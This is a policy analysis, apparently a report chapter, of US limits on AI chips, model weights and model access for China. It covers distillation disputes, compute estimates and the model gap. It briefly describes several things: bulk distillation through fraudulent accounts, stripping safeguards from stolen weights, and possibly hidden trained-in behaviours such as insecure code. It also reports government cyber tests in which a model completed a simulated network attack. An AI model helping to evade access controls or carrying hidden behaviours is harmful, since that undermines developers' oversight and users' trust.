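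The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that models above the threshold would make it much easier to build chemical or biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks. Anyone with the weights could also remove the developers' safeguards. Because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, BIS treated even one leak as an extreme risk and adopted a presumption of denial for export licenses to every country outside the group of close allies. It also wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop safety measures before the weights spread. These reasons concern terrorists and careless custodians as much as China. BIS also argued that American security requires American leadership in AI, a reason that concerns China more.

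BIS left several things out of the control:

- **Published weights.** BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that for the time being the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks.
- **Closed models weaker than the best open one.** Nobody would bother to steal a model when they could download a better one.
- **Use through an interface.** Foreign customers could still send questions to a model on the developer's servers.
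- **Most foreign employees.** Companies based in the United States or its close allies did not need a licence to show weights to their own foreign staff.

By 2026, the second exclusion would have freed more American models for export each time a Chinese company released a strong open-weight model. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in these models, as Woodward and Rogoyski observe. The last two exclusions show how much further the government went in June 2026, when it required licences for any foreign person's use of Anthropic's two most advanced models.

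The control also applied abroad. A model trained in Brazil, for example, could fall under US law if its developer used chips made with American technology, as nearly every developer working at that scale did.

### Allies object, and the rule lapses

Some of the governments in the middle group were military allies of the United States. The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* (Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) warned of artificial divisions in the EU's single market and harm to the three countries' AI industries. Members of the European Parliament raised the same problem in the debate *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), since a company in Germany could buy chips freely and its competitor in Austria could not. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2025) expected that countries like Poland might have to import the most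 advanced models because they could not train their own.

*Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Virkkunen, a European commissioner, used almost the same words 17 months later, after the June 2026 directive had cut off European users of Anthropic's models, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

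Nvidia opposed the rule from the day it came out, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) notes. The company had more to lose than most, because the caps would have limited its sales in well over a hundred countries.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two reasons: the requirements would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Both are objections to how the rule treated the middle group, and officials did not say what they thought of keeping weights from China.

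The rule then stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule rescinding parts of it to the White House budget office in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement legally counted as a rule. The GAO decided in 2026 that the order not to enforce the existing rule did count as one. The law firm Pillsbury points out that BIS had never submitted that order to Congress, which the law requires for rules.

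BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricted rented computing. In that document, BIS says the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA. BIS ended the control on model weights and its extension to foreign models, as Holland & Knight explains. It kept its worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made chips and an exception for companies that manufacture them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

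The United States dropped its only general control on model weights five months after it had used export law against a single developer's models. Officials can still act case by case, which lets them respond to a model's abilities rather than the number of operations used to train it. But developers can no longer look up in advance which models the government will restrict.

### Companies set their own limits

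OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in July 2024, before any government rule required it. Chinese programmers "shrugged" and turned to open models, mostly from the American company Meta, according to *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025), a New York Times article carried by The Star. By 2026 they could choose Chinese models instead, so a similar block now sends users to the competitors that American companies most want to hold back.

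A block based on location also misses Chinese companies that operate elsewhere. When Anthropic extended its ban to majority-Chinese-owned firms in September 2025, it said they had been gaining access through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic argues in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese law can force a business to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever its managers want and wherever they work. BIS had already made this military-civil fusion argument about chips.

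Anthropic also gave a commercial reason. It wrote that Chinese-owned firms could use its models to advance their own AI and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies, a group that includes Anthropic.

Anthropic's ban could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), which calls the ban the first by a major American AI company based on who owns the customer. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overstates the ban's novelty by calling it the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, since OpenAI had done so a year earlier.

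Google kept a looser policy than OpenAI or Anthropic. It offers its AI services in Hong Kong as well as Singapore, under terms that forbid customers from using the output to train rival models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access from Hong Kong, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

### The Singapore subsidiaries

These differences became a political issue in July 2026, when OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied advanced AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms with suspected links to the Chinese military. The OECD added the sales to its database of AI incidents and hazards (*OpenAI and Google Supply AI Models to Blacklisted Chinese Firms*, 2026), although they were legal. The Pentagon's list limits what the Defense Department may buy but does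 not stop anyone from selling to the companies on it.

OpenAI defended the sales, saying it serves Chinese-owned companies only in countries where it can apply its safeguards and detect abuse. According to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, it told the Financial Times that a customer's nationality alone should not be decisive. Google admitted that borders do little to stop a determined user. Alibaba and Tencent did not respond to the newspaper, and Baidu declined to comment. Alibaba has asked an American court to take it off the Pentagon's list, calling the designation arbitrary.

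OpenAI and Google earn money from these customers, but their policy can also be defended on security grounds, because a developer can see what a customer asks and cut the customer off. OpenAI had done that the month before, when it suspended users linked to Alibaba and reported them to the government. If the US wants China to depend on American technology, selling model answers, like renting out chips, is safer than selling chips outright.

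Chris McGuire, the former official who later criticised the chip approvals, wants to keep Chinese firms from using the most advanced models, whatever country they log in from. The Atlantic Council compares the problem to the trade in commercial spyware. Dozens of countries agreed in 2013 to control spyware exports, and sellers responded by setting up subsidiaries in countries with weaker rules. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers after Israel restricted it. The think tank recommends that AI companies and their resellers find out who ultimately owns each customer, and that officials track the people behind restricted firms as well as the firms' names.

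It also suggests expanding a BIS rule that extends export restrictions from a listed company to its affiliates. This expansion would not be enough here, because the rule applies to companies on the lists BIS uses for export control, and the Pentagon's list is not one of them. It would also be hard to explain why a subsidiary in Singapore may not use an American model when BIS has approved chip sales to its parent in China.

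### What distillation is

The weakness in OpenAI's defence is that it can't take back its answers, and a customer can use them to train another model. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google named this method distillation in 2015, describing it as a way to transfer what a large model had learned to a small one that is cheaper to run.

In the original version, the small model learns from the large model's probabilities as well as its final choice. Suppose the large model is given a photograph and assigns 90 per cent to "cat", 9 per cent to "lynx" and 1 per cent to "lorry". A person would just label it "cat". The small model learns more from each picture with the probabilities, because they also show that the animal looks more like a lynx than a lorry.

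A customer using a chatbot or a programming interface usually sees only text, but can still collect many questions and answers and train another model to respond in the same way. If the answers include worked solutions or computer code, the second model can learn some of the first one's methods as well as its facts.

Distillation saves compute because the first developer has already done the failed experiments and long training runs that taught its model to solve hard problems. The second developer still needs a capable base model, chips to train it further, and more chips to serve customers. Distillation therefore weakens the chip controls, but a company with very few chips could do little with the first model's answers.

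Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, also gets around a control on weights. The Diffusion Rule did not restrict the use of models through an interface, on the theory that the developer keeps control of the model. If a rival can rebuild a good part of a model from its answers, that theory is only partly right.

### From terms of service to national security

American AI companies' terms of service had long barred customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. In 2026 the companies began to describe violations as attacks and present them to Congress as a security matter.

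In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the company that had alarmed Washington most.

In April the White House science office issued a memorandum that treated the distillation of American models as a national security concern. In June Anthropic wrote to the Senate banking committee that it believed Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges. That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer's software can make in days, so individual accounts may not have looked unusual. The case for a coordinated campaign therefore depends on patterns across accounts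 that only Anthropic can see.

Anthropic's ban complicates the evidence, because Chinese programmers who want Claude for everyday work can't get it lawfully and have to hide where they are, often by paying a reseller. A large grey market would probably produce thousands of false accounts even if nobody trained a model on the answers. Anthropic may well be able to distinguish everyday use from a campaign to collect training data, since such a campaign would tend to repeat the same kinds of question in bulk. OpenAI's suspension of Alibaba-linked users in the same month offers some support, because OpenAI has its own records, though it shares Anthropic's interest in stopping competitors.

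There is less evidence for the suspicion about Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and said it would publish them by 27 July. Some people then speculated that Moonshot had trained it on American models' answers. Later that month the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and raised the possibility of sanctions, according to the Atlantic Council. How close K3 came to American models is not evidence of how Moonshot built it, and the February accusation concerned earlier conduct.

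DeepSeek has answered an older version of the charge, which OpenAI made after R1's release. In material published with its Nature paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had trained its base model on ordinary web pages. Some of these contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek said this was not deliberate. The explanation is plausible because people post chatbot answers all over the internet, though it doesn't address Anthropic's later claim about false accounts.

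### Is it copying, and does it matter?

Many researchers regard distillation as routine. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published six small models that it had made by training Chinese and American open models on R1's answers. The American companies object to competitors using the technique on their models without permission and under false names, which is a complaint about contracts and fraud rather than about distillation itself. Anthropic has asked Congress to make such unauthorized use clearly illegal, which suggests that current law does not clearly forbid it.

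It is much harder to establish how much distillation contributed to a Chinese model. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case produced 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the answers would total about 29 billion tokens. Alibaba said it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the answers would be equal to less than 0.1 per cent of that amount.

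Volume is a poor measure of the contribution, because developers first train a model on huge amounts of ordinary text and then refine it on a much smaller set of good examples, which greatly improves its reasoning and coding. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to make its six small models, and they became much better at mathematics. Alibaba allegedly collected 36 times as many. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the 800,000, and could hardly account for a leading model by themselves.

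A fair test of how much distillation helps would be to train the same model with and without answers from American models and compare the results. Only the Chinese developers could do that, and they have no reason to publish the results. The uncertainty matters for Anthropic's wider argument, which names distillation as one of two workarounds that have kept Chinese developers within months of the frontier. If their engineers would have kept up without distillation, stopping it would lengthen the American lead much less than Anthropic expects.

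American companies have also been accused of taking training data without permission. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the New York Times has been suing OpenAI since 2023 for training on its articles. Both developers argue that training on published text is fair use, and a judge in the Anthropic case accepted this for books the company had bought. A Chinese developer could make a similar argument about answers it had paid for. This weakens the American companies' claim to be victims of theft, but it doesn't affect the security argument, because a model that helps with cyberattacks is equally dangerous whoever owned its training text.

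### Whom do limits on models delay?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to think about what closing one route would achieve. The paper models how long different groups take to find a substitute for a model they are not allowed to use. If a group finds substitutes at an average rate of λ per year, its expected wait is 1/λ years. Where a group has several independent routes, such as theft, distillation, resellers and foreign models, their rates add up:

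λ = λ(theft) + λ(distillation) + λ(resellers) + λ(foreign models) + …

Commey assumes starting values of 0.95 for well-resourced adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software. With these values, the adversaries wait about 1.05 years and the defenders 1.43, so withholding the model gives the adversaries an average head start of four and a half months.

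Suppose distillation contributes 0.35 to the adversaries' rate of 0.95. If American companies could stop it completely, the rate would fall to 0.60 and the adversaries' wait would rise by about seven months to 1.67 years, putting them behind the defenders. If distillation contributes only 0.05, stopping it would lengthen the wait by less than a month. In practice, an adversary that lost one route would put more effort into the others, so both delays would be shorter.

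Limits on access hold back amateurs far more than they hold back Alibaba, because someone who can't train a model, steal one or run a network of false accounts has to wait for a public release. This fits BIS's stated reasons for controlling weights better than it fits containment. Keeping powerful weights private helps a lot against terrorists, but it delays China for an uncertain period and makes US allies wait too.

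### Chinese open-weight models in the United States

Export limits can't restrict models that Chinese companies give away, so some American politicians have proposed limits on using Chinese models in the United States.

Most of the proposals concern government use. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices within weeks of R1's release. In Congress, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act of February 2025 would do the same for federal agencies. The No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025 would bar agencies from using AI developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

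Senator Josh Hawley went much further in January 2025 with a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China. Critics pointed out that it could make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime. OpenAI took a position in between. In proposals to the White House that March, it called DeepSeek state-controlled and suggested that the US and its closest allies ban Chinese models that endanger users' privacy or security. OpenAI sells access to models that compete with the free Chinese ones. Any of these bills, like the chip bills, will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

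Supporters tend to treat DeepSeek's app and its downloadable weights as the same product. The app sends what its users type to servers in China, where the authorities can demand it. An American company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines sends no data to anyone. It still takes a risk, because the developer might have trained the model to write insecure code in some circumstances or to slant its answers on political subjects, and inspecting the weights won't reliably reveal this. That risk is a good reason to keep such models out of sensitive government systems, but a weaker reason to stop a retailer from using one to sort its email.

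A wider ban would also do little to hold China back. Chinese developers earn nothing directly from free downloads, and users outside the US could keep using their models. The ban would mainly benefit American companies that charge for their models, and it would hurt American start-ups and researchers who rely on free ones.

Washington could reach the same result without a new law. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot over distillation, American cloud companies might stop offering Kimi K3 rather than risk a violation. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that, for countries without their own frontier developers, open-weight models are a more capable fallback than most people assume, but also a more politically exposed one. A hospital in Portugal that switched to a Chinese model after losing access to Anthropic's in June 2026 could keep its copy of the weights whatever Washington decided, but it might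 have trouble finding an American cloud company willing to run them.

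## Have the limits slowed Chinese AI?

The limits may have reduced China's compute, held back its models and given its chipmakers new customers. Measuring any of these effects requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the limits, which nobody can observe. Chinese models might trail American ones by seven months today, but nobody could tell from that alone whether the gap would have been two months or ten if Nvidia had kept selling freely.

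Some evidence gives a partial picture of how Chinese AI would have developed without the limits. Refused licences and unfilled orders give some idea of what Chinese companies would have bought. If some Chinese developers lose access to American chips and others don't, researchers can compare their next models. The effect on Chinese chipmakers is harder to isolate, because Beijing was already subsidising them before 2022.

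### China's compute

BIS approved only about a quarter of the 3.4 million AI chips that companies asked to sell to China between December 2025 and May 2026. This is good evidence that the limits reduced China's compute, but it overstates the reduction because buyers who expect refusals tend to ask for more than they need, and Nvidia could not make enough chips for its existing customers. Beijing also kept out most of the chips BIS approved. Even Anthropic, which wants tighter limits, writes that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to compete, so China would probably have less compute than the US under any policy.

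According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese AI companies worry that a shortage of compute will leave them further behind, and developers at those companies blame export controls for the shortage. An executive at a large cloud company said more American chips would likely have a "huge, really huge" effect. Anthropic doesn't name these people, and they have a reason to stress their need because they want to buy the chips. But their remarks are more credible because they contradict Chinese officials and state media, who call the controls futile.

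The most quoted forecast of Chinese production comes from an analysis, also cited by Anthropic, of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans. The forecast is that the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's chips will equal 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output could still be growing quickly. If Nvidia's output tripled between the two years, Huawei's would have to grow by half to equal 2 per cent of it. The forecast assumes that both companies carry out their plans, and it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Because TPP does not account for memory, it is a better guide to training models than to running them.

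Anthropic cites a second study for the claim that the US would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the limits. This ratio is much lower than the 25 or 50 to 1 between Nvidia and Huawei, probably because it includes American chips that Chinese companies already own. It depends on a policy the US had not adopted when Anthropic wrote, and Anthropic gives neither a year nor the assumed amount of smuggling, so it is safer to treat the figure as a rough order of magnitude.

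Renting makes up a large part of what China has. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplies about 24 per cent of Chinese AI compute, though any such share depends on a total that should include smuggled chips, which nobody can count reliably. If the November 2026 rule ended all renting and nothing replaced it, China would keep 76 per cent of its compute, and the American advantage would grow by about a third:

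1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.32

An eightfold advantage would become about 10.5-fold. The actual effect should be smaller, because the rule allows small rentals without a licence and BIS can approve larger ones.

### What Chinese factories can make

China can't buy the best chipmaking machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres examined the main workaround in *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that favours tighter limits. Chinese factories use ASML's older "immersion" machines, which print with a longer wavelength of light through a layer of water. To get fine enough detail, the factories expose a chip's most critical layers two to four times.

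The extra steps are expensive and cause more defects. AEI estimates that SMIC would pay 40 to 50 per cent more than Taiwan's TSMC to make chips at the 5-nanometre level, and that as few as 20 per cent of them would work. But SMIC sold 7-nanometre chips as early as 2022 without an extreme ultraviolet machine. ASML shipped about 90 immersion machines to Chinese buyers in 2024. At 275 wafers an hour, each machine could in theory make about 2.4 million passes over wafers a year. AEI calculates that the 90 machines could support production of several million 7-nanometre wafers.

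Huawei's target for 2026 needs only a small part of that. It wants 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Suppose that a wafer holds 60 large dies and that only 20 per cent of them work:

1,600,000 ÷ (60 × 0.20) ≈ 133,000 wafers

Lithography is unlikely to hold Huawei back this year, even though the machines also make chips for phones and other products. AEI names memory and packaging as the other bottlenecks, and Anthropic says that China can't make high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, on a large scale. A ban on further machine sales would therefore matter more in later years. A ban on servicing could have an effect sooner, since the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML.

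AEI puts China's current production capacity at 1 to 2 per cent of that of the US-led chip industry. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI accelerators in 2025, but most of them contained silicon that TSMC had made and Huawei had stockpiled, so the shipments are a poor measure of what Chinese factories could produce. They also can't be compared directly with the 2026 target, because some accelerators contain more than one die.

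The limits may have made China's chip industry grow faster. The chip limits gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but the equipment limits made it harder for Huawei to supply them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that links American restrictions to more Chinese substitution of domestic technology. The timing of machine purchases also suggests some acceleration. The Netherlands did not extend its controls to the more capable immersion machines until September 2024, so Chinese firms had about two years to stockpile, and they accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's immersion sales in 2024. Some of those machines were no doubt for ordinary chips that China would have made anyway.

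The limits most likely increased demand for Chinese AI chips and the effort put into making them, while keeping output well below what the same effort would have achieved with the best chipmaking machines. AEI's account suggests that late and incomplete equipment controls worked out badly for Washington because they warned Chinese buyers before they stopped them.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

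Researchers usually measure the gap in months. They take a model's score on a set of tests and count how many months earlier the leading models first scored as well. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with an index that combines many tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a similar comparison by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

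Other researchers compare open-weight models with closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an estimate based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, made by Mozilla, which develops Firefox and advocates open models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry did the same for Epoch in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the lag in days.

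| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Digital Watch, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
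| Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry, late 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models | 93 days |

The open-weight figures only approximate China's lag. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but Anthropic says that Chinese developers have begun to keep their strongest models private. If so, the figures overstate the lag. They also leave out American models that the public can't use, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which makes the lag look smaller.

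The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't see in advance. One reason could be that developers tune their models for the public tests, deliberately or not.

Score comparisons are even less stable. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's best model 3 per cent behind in early October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The comparison used LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Two models with similar scores near the top of a test can still differ greatly on harder work.

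Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on another index, Artificial Analysis. It suggested that the gap could grow to nine months. Some of the change came from new tests in the index, and the article also relies on Barry's figure for hacking, which it presents as a gap in general intelligence. Raschka's figure of 93 days, published six days later, is a reason to doubt that Chinese models have suddenly fallen further behind.

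The general estimates for 2026 put Chinese models three to eight months behind. Epoch's index shows that no Chinese model has led the world at any time since 2023.

### How much of the gap could compute explain?

A rough calculation helps to connect the compute gap with the model gap. On Amodei's estimate, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. Meanwhile the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Multiplied together, these rates mean that the frontier advances by a factor of 8 to 14 a year in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more spending. A country with the same methods but one-eleventh of the compute would trail by:

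ln 11 ÷ ln 8 ≈ 1.15 years, or 14 months

ln 11 ÷ ln 14 ≈ 0.91 years, or 11 months

Chinese models are closer to American ones than that. The current compute ratio may be below 11, since that estimate assumed tighter limits. American compute is also split among several competing developers and many customers, so the ratio between an American training run and a Chinese one can be smaller than the national ratio. Distillation may account for some of the rest.

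By the same formula, doubling the American advantage in compute adds three to four months to the lag (ln 2 ÷ ln 14 and ln 2 ÷ ln 8, in years). If China would have had twice its present compute without the limits, the limits have set it back by about that much. Ending all remote access would raise the American advantage by a factor of 1.32 and add only about a month and a half. The formula treats all Chinese developers as one and assumes that they learn new methods as soon as Americans do, so it can't predict what will happen to any single company. But it suggests that moderate changes in compute change the lag by months, and that a lag of years would require a far larger difference in compute or methods.

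### The British and American test of Kimi K3

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which produces what users see on a website. A week later, two government bodies published a much less favorable comparison, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

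The first test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24 per cent. But it never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest models reached that stage in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

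The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | not given | 6 and 7 |

The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the models would have done less for ordinary customers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. The testers could run only some of their usual tests because of Moonshot's hosting arrangements, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wide.

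These caveats don't account for the difference between 0 and 20 attacks out of 41. The result is good evidence that in July a Chinese model could be near the frontier in one kind of programming and well behind it in hacking, which American officials worry about more. It is weaker evidence about compute, because Moonshot might have trained the model less on security work or had less good material for that training. For anyone defending a small, poorly protected company, the one complete attack matters more than the average, because the weights were due to become public within days.

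### The first delays after the November rule

The remote-access rule of November 2026 is the closest thing yet to an experiment, because it cuts off a source of compute that some Chinese developers depend on more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres with Nvidia chips. Others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware, and Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If the rule works as intended, Moonshot and Alibaba should lose more ground than the others in 2027.

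Moonshot seems to expect this. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, the company's usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Just before a new release, a company's best model is as old as the interval between releases, and on average it is half that old. A 12-month interval would therefore make Moonshot's best available model three months older on average, even if each new model came just as close to the frontier on its release day.

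Zhipu, which also trades as Z.AI, has missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better American defences against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new rule could push the release into 2027. The rule is very unlikely to have caused the November delay, since it took effect on the 19th and existing data-centre operators have until February to get a licence. All of this comes from anonymous sources, and a company that is late for other reasons may have an incentive to blame American policy.

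Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the defences against distillation affect post-training, the stage that refines a finished base model, and so delay intermediate releases first. The loss of rented chips affects the large pretraining runs that build a new base model, so the effect of the rule would appear mainly in the next generation of flagship models.

Chan expects the gap to widen at first, but Chinese AI to become less vulnerable to supply restrictions over time. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Comparing developers won't isolate the effect of the chips, because developers chose their hardware for their own reasons. If DeepSeek does well on Huawei chips, it might also have done well on Nvidia's.

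### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Critics of the limits argue that Chinese engineers learned to use chips more efficiently because they were short of them. The usual example is DeepSeek's work using chips with slow links between them. Another is GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that Zhipu released in November 2026 and says performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

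Low prices are weak evidence that the limits haven't slowed Chinese AI. In AISI's tests, a long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' list prices. But V4 Pro got less far, and its price may not reflect what DeepSeek spends to run it. Bloomberg Intelligence describes a "brutal price war" in China and thinks the industry could remain unprofitable until 2030.

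Jin and colleagues looked for the effect by searching the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for work on six topics, including compressing models, using less memory and training with less compute. They found that China's output on these topics rose relative to America's after the October 2022 controls. However, they compared numbers of contributions. Comparing the share of each country's AI research that went to efficiency would be a better test, because Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall and the numbers could have risen without any change in researchers' priorities.

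Anthropic replies that efficient methods are no substitute for compute. It argues that researchers need chips to run the experiments that produce these methods, and that a better method multiplies whatever compute its owner has. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, gives some support to the point about experiments. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* says that compute shortages leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas, and that this makes it harder for the companies to attract Chinese researchers who work in the US.

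A more efficient method multiplies the effective compute of whoever uses it, so it narrows China's gap with the US only until American developers adopt it too. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the US has 11. A method that doubles efficiency gives China the equivalent of 2 units, and the ratio falls to 5.5 to 1. If American developers then adopt the method, they have the equivalent of 22 units, and the ratio returns to 11 to 1. Chinese developers often publish their methods along with their weights, so they tend to lose this advantage quickly.

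Scarcity can still change what people work on. An engineer with plenty of fast chips has little reason to spend months getting around slow connections between them, and the experiments that lead to such workarounds can be fairly small. Some of the gains may also stay in China, because software written to get the most out of Huawei's chips does little for a company that uses Nvidia's. It is plausible, then, that the limits made Chinese developers more efficient, but much less plausible that this gain outweighed the compute they lost. The executives who complain of shortages evidently don't think it did.

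### Open-weight models and the study of forks

The limits may also have encouraged Chinese developers to give their models away. AEI says these developers lack the compute to serve their models to the whole world. If they publish the weights, others can run the models on their own chips.

Jin and colleagues tested the related idea that Chinese programmers turn to open AI software when Washington tightens its policy. They counted forks on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes to use or change it. They looked at the five weeks before and after each of four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the further controls of December 2024.

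Around these events, projects related to language models each gained an extra 0.143 forks a week from the group associated with China and 0.012 from the group associated with the US. That is one extra fork per project every seven weeks from the first group and one every 83 weeks from the second. The paper also compares these projects with ones unrelated to language models, to account for general changes in activity on the site.

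They call the result an association, and there are good reasons to go no further:

- **Location.** They guessed where programmers were from the time of day, assigning forks up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the US. GitHub's records use Universal Time, in which 17:00 is about midday in New York and evening in Europe. The Chinese group would therefore include most of the working day in Europe and India, and the morning on the American east coast.
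- **Choice of events.** The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised chipmaking in the United States. It is an odd event to include in a study of restrictions on China.
- **Other news.** Developers released the image generator Stable Diffusion two weeks after the CHIPS Act and DeepSeek's V3 model three weeks after the December 2024 controls. Either release could have set off a wave of forks.
- **Existing trends.** Chinese policy already favoured open-source software before the chip controls. Jin and colleagues trace that support back to 2015.

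A more convincing study would use programmers' stated locations and include Japan and South Korea, which share China's working hours but did not face the limits. If forks rose as much in those two countries, American policy probably did not cause the increase in China.

Chinese open-weight models have become popular. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models, seven of the ten most used in August 2026 were open-weight models from China, by Mozilla's count. OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models and prices, and its figures exclude most of the business that OpenAI and Anthropic do directly with customers. Usage is also a poor guide to revenue, since closed models took 96 per cent of the revenue there between May and September 2025.

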